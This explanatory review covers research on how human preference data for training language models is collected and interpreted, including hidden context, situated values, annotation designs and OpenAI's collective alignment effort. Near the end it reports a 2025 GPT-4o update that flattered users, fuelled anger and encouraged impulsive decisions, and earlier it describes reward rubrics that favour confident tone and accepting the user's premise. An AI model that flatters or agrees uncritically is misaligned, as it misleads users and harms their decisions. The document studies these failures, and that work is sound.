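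These percentages leave out the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the two responses in helpfulness or harmlessness. It gave only yes-or-no labels, so it couldn't record that one helpful response was more helpful than another. The researchers read some pairs themselves and often couldn't tell the responses apart.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a newer method from OpenAI. One language model writes a rubric, a second uses it to judge pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning favours rubrics that lead the second model to the same choices as the reward model. The resulting rubric is a readable description of what the reward model seems to score highly.

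Sodhi and colleagues compared reward models for two groups. Group A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while group B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for group A put relevance and concrete results first, even when a response contained minor inaccuracies, and included a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise. The rubric for group B stressed accuracy, following instructions exactly and short refusals. The researchers see a risk that group A's preferences will lead to flattery and made-up facts.

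Because the experts in group B knew the policies, they may have been, in Coyne's terms, extending OpenAI's judgment, while the ordinary users gave their own. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, and Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics reflect those differences as well as differences in preference.

ARGO also describes a reward model rather than the people whose preferences it models. Rubrics reached about 76% accuracy when trained on the reward model's labels, but about 64% when trained on users' own choices. The researchers attribute this gap to the reward model smoothing out noise, but it would also smooth out real disagreement between users.

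In another test, a reward model for web pages preferred an attractive page with broken buttons to a plainer one. Sodhi and colleagues treat this as a gap between what the model rewards and what developers want. However, the people who supplied the training data had been asked to compare pages by their aesthetics, so the model may have learned to reward what they were asked to judge.

### Why comparing datasets rarely isolates the interface

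It is tempting to read the reversals between datasets as effects of task design. But the datasets differ in almost everything at once:

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Who judged them | What the judges were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Anthropic's early models | Crowdworkers | Picking the more helpful response, or the more harmful one |
| Chatbot Arena | Many companies' models | Visitors to the site | Voting on answers to their own questions |
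| PRISM | 21 models | Participants in a study | Scoring answers, often about values or controversies |
| Community Alignment | One model, told to vary its values | Annotators in five countries | Choosing among four answers |
| Reddit | Other Reddit users | Reddit users | Upvoting comments |

Chatbot Arena visitors who ask for something forbidden naturally dislike a refusal, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers were testing a model's safety. The same person could vote against refusals on Chatbot Arena and for them in Anthropic's task without changing their views.

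The mix of prompts alone could produce the reversal on neutrality, even if annotators' preferences and the interface were the same in both datasets. Suppose a neutral answer wins 65% of the time on controversial questions and 35% of the time on all others. If 80% of a dataset's prompts are controversial, neutrality wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% of the time. If only 20% are controversial, it wins 41% of the time. These hypothetical results are close to the 58.0% and 40.8% that Findeis and colleagues found in PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but they don't prove that the prompts explain the actual difference.

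Movva and colleagues write the probability of any record in a preference dataset as a product of three parts:

P(record) = P(prompt) × P(two responses, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and responses)

The interface, the instructions and the annotators' values all affect the last part most directly. An audit of finished data can't separate these influences when every annotator had the same instructions and interface.

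Movva and colleagues' comparison of PRISM with Community Alignment comes closest to isolating one element of design. Both projects used the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM's responses differed from one another mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether they suggested practical steps or a change of mindset. The researchers attribute this to how each project generated its responses, which is plausible, but the prompts also differed. PRISM also asked for controversial conversations, whereas many Community Alignment prompts came from a model instructed to avoid politics.

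Finding measurable preferences requires no annotators, so a developer could settle this question cheaply by generating responses to the same prompts in both ways and comparing the features that vary. To learn how instructions or screens affect annotators' choices, the developer would have to randomly assign annotators to different versions, as Kern and colleagues did with tweets, and then audit each version's data separately.

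## What standard annotation leaves out about the person and the situation

Randomly assigning annotators to different screens can show how far a screen shifts their choices, but it can't recover facts that nobody wrote down, such as whether an annotator has a parent with dementia or whether the father in the prompt lives near a bus stop. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that facts like these determine what a value means in a particular case, and that RLHF leaves most of them out.

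### Values that depend on the situation

The argument draws on feminist epistemology, the study of how gender and social position affect what people come to know. Donna Haraway held that knowledge always comes from a particular position, and Sandra Harding held that people at the margins of a society notice things its dominant groups miss. Arzberger and colleagues extend this idea to values, which they call situated because people's circumstances affect what a value means, how to fulfil it and how much it matters compared with other values. This extension needs its own evidence, since two people can know different things about a case and still care about the same things.

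One definition of a situation is the combination of the user (mood, past experiences), the AI (its tone and interface) and the surrounding context (culture, friends, environment) at one point in time. By this definition, an annotator working through a queue of comparisons is in a different situation from someone using the finished chatbot at home, even if both read the same words.

The table applies the three kinds of variation to the paper's own example, hate speech, and to the father who drives.

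| What varies | Hate speech | The father who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Some people hear "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" as hate speech, others as a political opinion | Respect could mean telling him the truth or sparing him humiliation |
| Means | A racial slur is openly hateful, while a remark that certain people don't belong can be hateful without one offensive word | Taking the keys may keep him safe in a city with buses but strand him in the countryside |
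| Relative importance | People and organisations differ in how they weigh hate speech against freedom of speech | Safety may outweigh independence if he drives his grandchildren to school |

The paper's example of fairness illustrates varying means better than hate speech does, because a slur and a hint are ways of expressing hatred, not ways of fulfilling a value. If fairness means doing as much as possible for the people who are worst off, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, a lender should take particular care not to approve loans that people can't repay, while a hospital should take particular care not to miss an illness. Both interpret fairness the same way, but they have to avoid opposite kinds of error.

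### Five limits of the annotation task

Most annotation tasks ask for a single measure of how good a response is, much like a thumbs-up on YouTube. Arzberger and colleagues accept that this shows what people like, but consider it too coarse to show how someone interprets a value or ranks it against other values.

They also find that the task gives people little help putting their values into words. Interviewers can use techniques such as laddering, in which they keep asking why something matters, but the results are hard to collect on a large scale or turn into training data. If people form some preferences during the task, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues, they may also need time to reflect before they have anything definite to report.

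*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) offers some support for the claim that people describe their preferences poorly. In an experiment on choices involving risk, AI agents predicted people's later choices better from their earlier choices than from their stated preferences. As few as two choices could be as informative as the statements. This also counts in favour of the bare choices that Arzberger and colleagues criticise.

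The other study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what PRISM participants had called important with how they later rated responses. People who put more weight on a quality, such as creativity or safety, did not reliably favour responses that scored higher on a textual measure of it. They did tend to favour models that *other* participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings, but were a poor guide to which concrete features they would reward.

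The third limit is that annotators usually don't give reasons, so people with different values can leave identical records. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. One, from Singapore, cared mainly about accuracy, while the other, from China, cared about public safety and social order.

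Yao and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasons PRISM participants gave in written feedback on conversations about values and controversies. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Even among the quarter of response pairs that differed most in values, the share mentioning such agreement was 10.4%. However, people may call a response helpful because it fits their values.

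The fourth limit, which Arzberger and colleagues consider the most important, is that nobody records the situation in which an annotator made a judgment. The fifth is that quality checks such as planted questions and majority votes assume every item has one true answer. The researchers would still check annotators against one another, but only within groups of similar people, so someone has to decide who counts as similar.

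### The stressed annotator

Arzberger and colleagues give a hypothetical example of what can go wrong when the record omits the annotator's situation. An annotator asks a model for advice on dealing with stress. One response offers practical coping strategies, and the other offers sympathy and encouragement. The annotator is acutely stressed and wants comfort, so they pick the sympathetic response. The record doesn't mention the stress, so training treats the choice as a general preference for sympathy, and the model may end up giving less practical help to people who need it.

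One such annotator makes little difference, but a common state of mind could. These numbers are invented:

| Annotators | Share of the total | Choose sympathy | Best-fitting score difference (sympathy − practical advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 60% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Not distressed | 40% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone | 100% | 62% | 0.49 |

Annotators as a group choose sympathy 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of the time. A reward model trained only on these pooled choices scores sympathy higher for everyone, including the people who would choose practical advice 80% of the time. An assistant that always offered sympathy would give people the response they prefer 62% of the time. Offering sympathy only to distressed people and practical advice to the rest would raise that to 86%. If fewer than about 43% of the annotators had been distressed, the assistant would have learned to give everyone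 practical advice.

Arzberger and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case and don't estimate how often it happens. The annotator in the example also wrote the prompt, so a good response should take the annotator's distress into account, and a developer would want the model to learn from it. An annotator judging a stranger's prompt may be just as distressed, but the developer would want the model to ignore that distress because it isn't evidence of what the stranger needs.

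### What hidden context does to the scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the same problem mathematically. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's stress. The question the annotator was asked is also hidden context if a developer mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness without labeling which is which.

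They prove that, with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model puts responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. Apart from a constant factor, this is a response's average chance of beating each of the others:

Borda count of A = average of P(A over each other response)

The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often. To see what it implies, add a joke to the stress example as a third response. Suppose almost everyone prefers practical advice to the joke, but people who aren't distressed find sympathy irritating and usually prefer even the joke.

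| Response | Beats sympathy | Beats practical advice | Beats the joke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | – | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Practical advice | 38% | – | 95% | 66.5% |
| Joke | 38% | 5% | – | 21.5% |

People still prefer sympathy to practical advice 62% of the time, yet practical advice now gets the highest score because it does so well against the joke. The joke has changed the order of the other two responses even though hardly anyone wants it. This case is idealised, since real datasets rarely contain every pairing of responses to a prompt, but it shows that when context is hidden, scores don't always follow the majority's preference.

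The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs each well-off student 1 point of usefulness and gains each low-income student 20 points, and that 80% of the users are well off:

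average gain = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it. The comparisons would look the same if low-income students gained only 2 points, but mentioning the grant would then be worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also warn that a system that gives great weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

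Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. They tested two versions on Anthropic's data, where the hidden context was whether annotators judged helpfulness or harmlessness. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone and 77% with the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% with the two combined. The drop shows that the combined data is missing information.

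The researchers then scored each response by the low end of its range and tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the better of the two new versions. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method can flag a response on which people's judgments conflict, but it doesn't explain why they conflict.

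### Do priorities change from case to case?

Yao and colleagues built a dataset, Re³Culture, that links people's general values to their priorities in concrete cases. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a questionnaire on ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including conformity and self-direction. They then chose realistic questions on topics such as family and work. For each one, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote a response.

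People's answers to a questionnaire about their general values only weakly predicted their priorities in concrete cases, such as whether they put self-direction above conformity. The answers put pairs of values in the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person's own answers still predicted their priorities better than the answers of people with very different values did.

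How participants weighed conformity against self-direction depended on the topic. They rated conformity above self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153 on a normalised scale), but far below it on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

This doesn't quite show that people's values change from case to case. A language model translated participants' ranked values into Schwartz's ten, and any errors would have pulled the 53% closer to chance. A question about choosing a career also has more to do with self-direction than with conformity, whoever answers it, so someone with stable values might rank the two differently there than in a question about obeying the law.

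The exact ranking of values also seems to have made only a modest difference to what people wrote. An AI judge found 95.3% of the responses consistent with the participant's ranked values. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the responses unchanged, it still found 84.5% consistent.

Ratings of actual chatbot responses also vary with the situation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used PRISM data to estimate how much weight people gave to features such as length and formatting. For most features, the weight varied at least as much across one person's conversations as it did between people. Length, for example, mattered more in conversations about controversial topics. The estimates for any individual are rough because the median participant had only six conversations.

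### Experiments that supply the context

A more direct test is to give people the missing context and see whether they judge differently. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Contextualized Evaluations* with questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. Three language models were consistent in labeling 1,881 of 3,580 questions from existing test sets as needing more context. The researchers had models supply that context by writing about nine follow-up questions, with answers, for each original question.

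Human evaluators then compared pairs of responses. Some saw no context. Others saw the context, and in one condition the models had also seen it before responding. For each pair of models, the table shows the share of evaluators who agreed with the majority, averaged over 100 questions.

| Models compared | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for evaluators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
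| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose every time, but only the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. Evaluators who saw the context also gave fewer reasons based on surface features such as style. Some of this may come from the task design, because these evaluators first had to check each response against every follow-up answer, and Hosking and colleagues had found that going through a checklist changes people's overall scores.

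Context also reversed a ranking. Without it, people preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest tied. When both the evaluators and the models had the context, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. But when only the evaluators had it, people still preferred Gemini, by 51% to 41%. The human reversal therefore seems to come from the models writing different responses, not from people changing their minds about the same ones. AI judges, however, did reverse their verdict on the same responses.

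*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which the context determines the better response. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about vitamins and history is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, while one about sales is better for a business competition. Without the context, models could do no better than chance. Given a description of the scenario, existing models picked the right response 63% to 81% of the time, and a small model trained on such examples did so 96% of the time.

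These results show that models can use context, but not how often real preferences depend on it, because the researchers designed every example so that the preference reverses when the context changes. They also tested the models on 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, adding a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the responses. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 72.0% to 77.1%, but raised the specially trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%.

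Some models ignored the context altogether. When the researchers instructed a small version of Llama 3 to rate *bad* responses higher, it still rated the originally preferred response higher 86.5% of the time on one dataset.

### How much of the situation to record

Arzberger and colleagues describe a situation as a "near infinite amount of factors", but argue that meeting their demand doesn't require developers to treat every situation separately. They say situations have a lot in common, and developers can often identify groups with shared values by factors such as culture or location.

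The evidence for this reply is mixed. In Re³Culture, people from the same culture who were dealing with the same topic had the most similar priorities, so some grouping does help. But questionnaire values differed nearly as much between demographic groups within a culture as between cultures (0.306 against 0.354 on the paper's distance measure). In PRISM, adding people's demographics and experience with language models made predictions of their choices slightly less accurate.

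Pitis and colleagues suggest a more promising approach, inferring a short profile from a person's choices. They invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. Their trained model predicted these choices 53% of the time with no profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the real profile. But a model acting out a written profile is probably more consistent than a person. With PRISM's real participants, the best source of personal information improved predictions by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's preferences improved them by 1.11.

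A developer also needs only the facts about a situation that would change which response is better. Malaviya and colleagues applied this rule to their follow-up questions. In the father's case, those facts would include whether he has had a near miss and whether anyone else can drive him, but probably not his favourite music.

Another objection is that some values may hold in every situation. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and many people would put the wrongness of cruelty for its own sake in this category. Arzberger and colleagues leave room for such values by saying that situated values rest on a normative basis, such as act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness. But if happiness always matters most, only the means of achieving it vary with the situation.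 That is hard to reconcile with their stronger claim that it may be impossible to define a value concretely before a situation arises.

Two annotators comparing answers about whether a father should keep driving could agree completely on how to weigh safety against independence and still choose differently, because one pictures a father who gets lost and the other pictures a father who drives half a mile to the shops. Describing the father would remove this source of disagreement, and any disagreement that remained would be better evidence that the annotators' values differ.

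Models can also infer a good deal of context from the prompt. Arzberger and colleagues accept that a prompt affects a response's tone, but say that models fail to adapt to the values at stake in a situation. They cite a 2023 article, which is weak evidence about current models. A stronger reply is that people often leave relevant context out of their prompts. Suppose two in three of the distressed annotators in the earlier example mention their distress in the prompt. A reward model could then learn to favour sympathy for those prompts and practical advice for the others. People would get the response they prefer 70% of the time, up from 62% but still well below 86%, because the remaining distressed users would get practical advice.

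Pitis and colleagues separate the two ways in which such a model can go wrong:

error in the score difference ≤ error when the model knows the context + change in the prediction when it guesses the wrong context

In the stress example, a model might be perfectly accurate about both groups and still misclassify a distressed user as calm. The first term would then be zero, but the second would be about 3.6, the distance between 2.20 and −1.39.

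When a prompt leaves out details about the user, a model has to make assumptions, which may suit some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers would serve different users. It gave higher ratings for Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings matched Gemini's only weakly on income (a correlation of 0.28) and moderately on culture (0.53) and age (0.65), so the pattern for income is the least certain. A deployed assistant can avoid some of these assumptions by asking the user a question, but an annotator comparing two finished responses has to imagine the user, and the standard record doesn't include what they imagined.

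## Asking annotators for reasons and circumstances

Annotators could report what they imagined if they were asked. Someone who preferred response A (take the father's keys) to response B (book a driving assessment together) could mark the sentence that decided their choice, explain why it mattered, or mention that they had pictured a father who gets lost on the way home. Several recent projects have collected this kind of information, with the extra effort ranging from about half a minute per comparison to a three-hour workshop.

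### Marking passages

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged parts of a response as well as the whole. The responses were answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. In a pilot, three people highlighted passages and explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then highlighted passages in pairs of responses, ticked reasons for each passage and chose the better response.

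The 277 annotated responses contain 1,303 disliked passages but only 145 liked ones. The researchers gave each response back to Llama with the annotator's marks and had it rewrite one disliked passage at a time. Each new version counted as preferred to the one before it.

Suppose an annotator chooses A but marks "take the keys if he refuses" as too harsh. An ordinary comparison records all of A as chosen, including the part the annotator disliked. With this method, Llama would soften that passage, and the data would include a pair in which the softer version is preferred.

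The researchers trained Llama on different kinds of pairs, and four people judged the resulting models in 263 comparisons. The table gives the models' Elo scores, which are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Ordinary choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original response and first revision | 277 | 1525 |
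| Original response and final revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of the revision | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last model and the one trained on ordinary choices means people would prefer the last model's responses about 73% of the time, though with so few comparisons the plausible range is 51% to 81%. Training on every step was not significantly better than training on the original and final versions alone.

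The experiment had no condition in which Llama revised its responses without human marks, so some of the gain may come from rewriting alone. The researchers also didn't test whether the ticked reasons helped or whether highlights alone would have been enough.

When all four annotators marked the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which response was better (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues don't think this shows active disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might well accept one another's marks if asked. That is plausible, and showing annotators one another's marks would test it.

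### Written reasons

A highlight shows where a problem is, but a written reason can show that two people reacted to the same feature in opposite ways. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had twenty people each compare the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. Any two of them agreed on the better screen only 62% of the time. Thirteen came back to explain their choices on the 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some had picked a screen because it was dark, and others had rejected it for that reason. Some valued pictures that others found distracting.

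Participants saw their earlier choice, wrote a short reason for it and could then change the choice. They left 92.7% of the 1,378 choices unchanged and revised about 100. This is some evidence that the choices were not random, even on the most contested pairs. But people who can see their earlier answer may look for reasons to defend it. A fairer test would hide the earlier choice and have a second group choose again without giving reasons.

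Choices can also be ambiguous in a way that reasons clear up. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used a survey in which 1,376 people advised a Dutch municipality on energy policy. Each person divided 100 points among six policies and could explain why. The survey's annotators had identified the values in these explanations, and Liscio and colleagues concentrated on the five most common. They first linked a policy to a value if at least 20 explanations for that policy mentioned it. From the choices alone, a person's score for a value is:

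value score = sum of the points given to every policy linked to that value

Suppose a participant gives 60 points to "the municipality takes the lead" and 40 to "inhabitants do it themselves", explaining the first choice by the need for leadership and the second by self-determination. Both policies are linked to all five values, so from the points alone every value scores 100, and the choices give no information about this person's priorities. The researchers' combined method then removes the links that the participant's reasons don't support.

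| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after using the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 100 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 100 | 40 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 0 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 0 |

When choices and reasons conflict, the method gives priority to the reasons. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. A value that influenced a deliberate choice should therefore appear in the explanation. Estimates that dealt with these conflicts were closer to human evaluators' judgments. However, the zeros in the table can be too low, because a participant may care about cost but not mention it, either because it seems too obvious or because the text box is small.

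Liscio and colleagues recognise that a conflict between someone's choices and reasons can also come from a language model misreading the explanation, and they propose following up with the people whose choices and reasons differ most. In a simulation, choosing whom to ask this way did not substantially improve on standard methods. The approach may also not work for many people, because it compares choices with reasons and 500 of the 1,376 participants gave no reasons.

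### What PRISM recorded about its participants

Kirk and colleagues collected much more about each person for PRISM. Before talking to any model, 1,500 people from 75 countries gave their demographic details, described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for an ideal AI. They also used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety.

In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the numeric score. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. Afterwards, participants rated that model on the qualities from the survey, indicated which of those qualities had influenced their choice, and wrote feedback.

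People's answers before and after the conversations correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the task itself may have interfered. Nearly everyone surveyed considered factuality, fluency and helpfulness important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about how important it was for an AI to reflect their own values, which averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Comparisons of responses would hide this disagreement. Some participants apparently don't want an AI that reflects their values, although much alignment research tries to give them one.

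PRISM's demographic data explain a little about which topics people raise with a chatbot. Of the estimated links between an identity trait and a topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender issues more often than men did. But people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People also rated answers differently even when the prompts were the same.

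Demographic data are more useful for checking who is served worse when a developer listens to only one group. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by having groups of 100 people choose a model for everyone. In the US sample, a model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the whole population less well than one chosen by 100 representative people. A model chosen by 100 white people suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when it was one of four options.

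A fixed profile can't show when a trait affected a rating. A participant's profile might describe her as a 52-year-old woman whether she is asking about pasta or about her father's driving. It probably doesn't mention that she spent three years looking after a parent, and it can't show whether that experience influenced her rating.

### Asking annotators how their background matters

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to describe, while making a judgment, how their social position and experience (their positionality) bore on it. They call this "reflexive annotating". Arzberger also led the earlier paper on the limits of standard annotation.

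The task had three stages:

1. Participants named their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted how each of these had affected their lives, for better or worse, in areas such as work and education.
3. They rated the fairness of two texts. Then they highlighted fair or unfair passages, attached one or more identity tags, such as "gender" or "class", to each passage and explained the connection.

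The texts were a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a skincare product. The researchers had filled both with cues about fairness. Thirty crowd workers took part and spent an average of 32 minutes on the task, with a range of 10 to 67 minutes. Five also gave hour-long interviews.

Participants drew on different parts of their background for different texts. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's mention of a male-dominated executive team, and her ethnicity when she objected to the skincare advertisement's treatment of darker skin. A fixed profile would have attached the same description to both judgments. Other participants reasoned about experiences they hadn't had. One man said he had never faced discrimination in hiring but could easily imagine how it would feel.

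Reflection also changed some judgments. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak perfect English. An ordinary record would contain only her first answer. The paper doesn't count how many people reconsidered. A developer with both answers would still have to decide which to use.

The identity tags were less reliable than the explanations. The same woman wrote that people on low incomes might feel excluded by the luxury product, but tagged the passage "gender". She also mentioned beauty standards for women, so the tag fit part of her explanation but missed her main point. Explanations could be unclear too. A participant who highlighted the word "exclusive" wrote only that the text used it, which doesn't show whether she found it attractive or unfair. In an interview, another participant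 said she had left out her approval of a passage because she thought it was obvious.

The task was emotionally demanding for some people. One man found it upsetting to remember childhood pressure to fit in, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uneasy about sharing personal details until she learned that the recruitment site would not pass them on. Some participants wrote almost nothing, such as "Women". The researchers interpret these answers as deliberate withdrawal rather than misunderstanding. That may be true for some, but a one-word answer looks much the same whether the writer is protecting their privacy, confused or in a hurry.

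The study had no control group and trained no model, so it can't show that the reflection changed people's judgments or that the extra data improve a model. In the first two stages, everyone also thought about ethnicity, gender and ability before rating anything, which may be why those subjects came up so often. Someone who would otherwise have judged the job advertisement as a former secretary might judge it as a woman because she had just read a question about gender. A control group could rate the same texts first and explain their ratings afterwards, with no identity questions.

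### Interviews and votes on values

A developer can ask people which values a response should follow, instead of asking about the responses themselves. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried their method for this, Moral Graph Elicitation, with 500 people chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about a son who won't do his homework, or a question about the weapons used by the rioters of January 6, 2021.

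A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked participants what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone replied with a slogan, it asked about a time when they had acted on the value behind it, or about a person they admired. It then summarised the answers on a "values card". In the father's case, two people who would both have ticked a box marked "respect" might get different cards. One might list "chances for him to describe his own driving" and "decisions he can still make himself", and the other "telling him the truth before anyone else does".

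GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants voted on whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, ranks a value highly when many arrows lead to it, especially from other highly ranked values.

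The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value's position in the graph was fair. The ranking also gave weight to relevant experience without anyone deciding in advance who counted as an expert. The most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion, "informed autonomy", rose towards the top as more votes came in, whereas a simple vote count would have moved it down slightly.

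But the researchers had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story rather than comparing two values. They could test this by showing half the participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction. If most people approved of that change as well, the arrows would be poor evidence of which value people consider wiser. The researchers also didn't train a model, so the study doesn't show how an assistant based on the graph would behave.

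### Diaries of real use

All of these participants except those in PRISM judged texts or questions that researchers had given them. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) started from problems people had met in their own work. Twelve academics from different fields kept diaries of moments when a chatbot's answer didn't fit the situation. They noted what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they tried next and how it ended. In four workshops of about three hours each, they discussed why these moments mattered, which values were at risk and how they would like to respond.

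Most entries described ordinary failures, such as invented sources or code fixes that were offered confidently but didn't work. The discussions connected some of these failures to values. One participant had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another had asked for advice on protecting distressed research participants, and the chatbot suggested that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis was a flaw in the study's design. Both answers might look fine to an annotator who didn't know about the participant's research.

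The participants proposed features such as a map of the regions an answer draws on and sliders for trading one value against another. They also saw declining to use the model as a legitimate response, particularly when their work involved vulnerable people. Ordinary preference data would miss that response, because people who decline to use the model don't rate its answers.

The participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, and nobody built or tested the proposed features. The study is useful for learning what a feedback screen might ask, but it doesn't show that people would keep answering such questions during a working day.

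### Turning reasons into rules

OpenAI has used people's reasons to revise its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added their own. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of GPT-5 Thinking, which it had instructed to apply the Model Spec.

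People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure is based on pairs of responses, random rankings would agree with people's 50% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

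OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the written reasons supported them. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this preference.

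OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others, partly because of safety policies and product plans. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. If a participant wrote that the father "should have a say", a researcher might turn this into a rule about always consulting people with dementia, though the participant may have been thinking only of the early stages. In a later article, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public input.

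### Thumbs from real users

User feedback has an advantage over all these studies because the person giving it has a real problem and will live with the consequences. But a thumbs-up doesn't record the problem, the reason for the rating or the consequences. The stored conversation may contain some of the circumstances if the user mentioned them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

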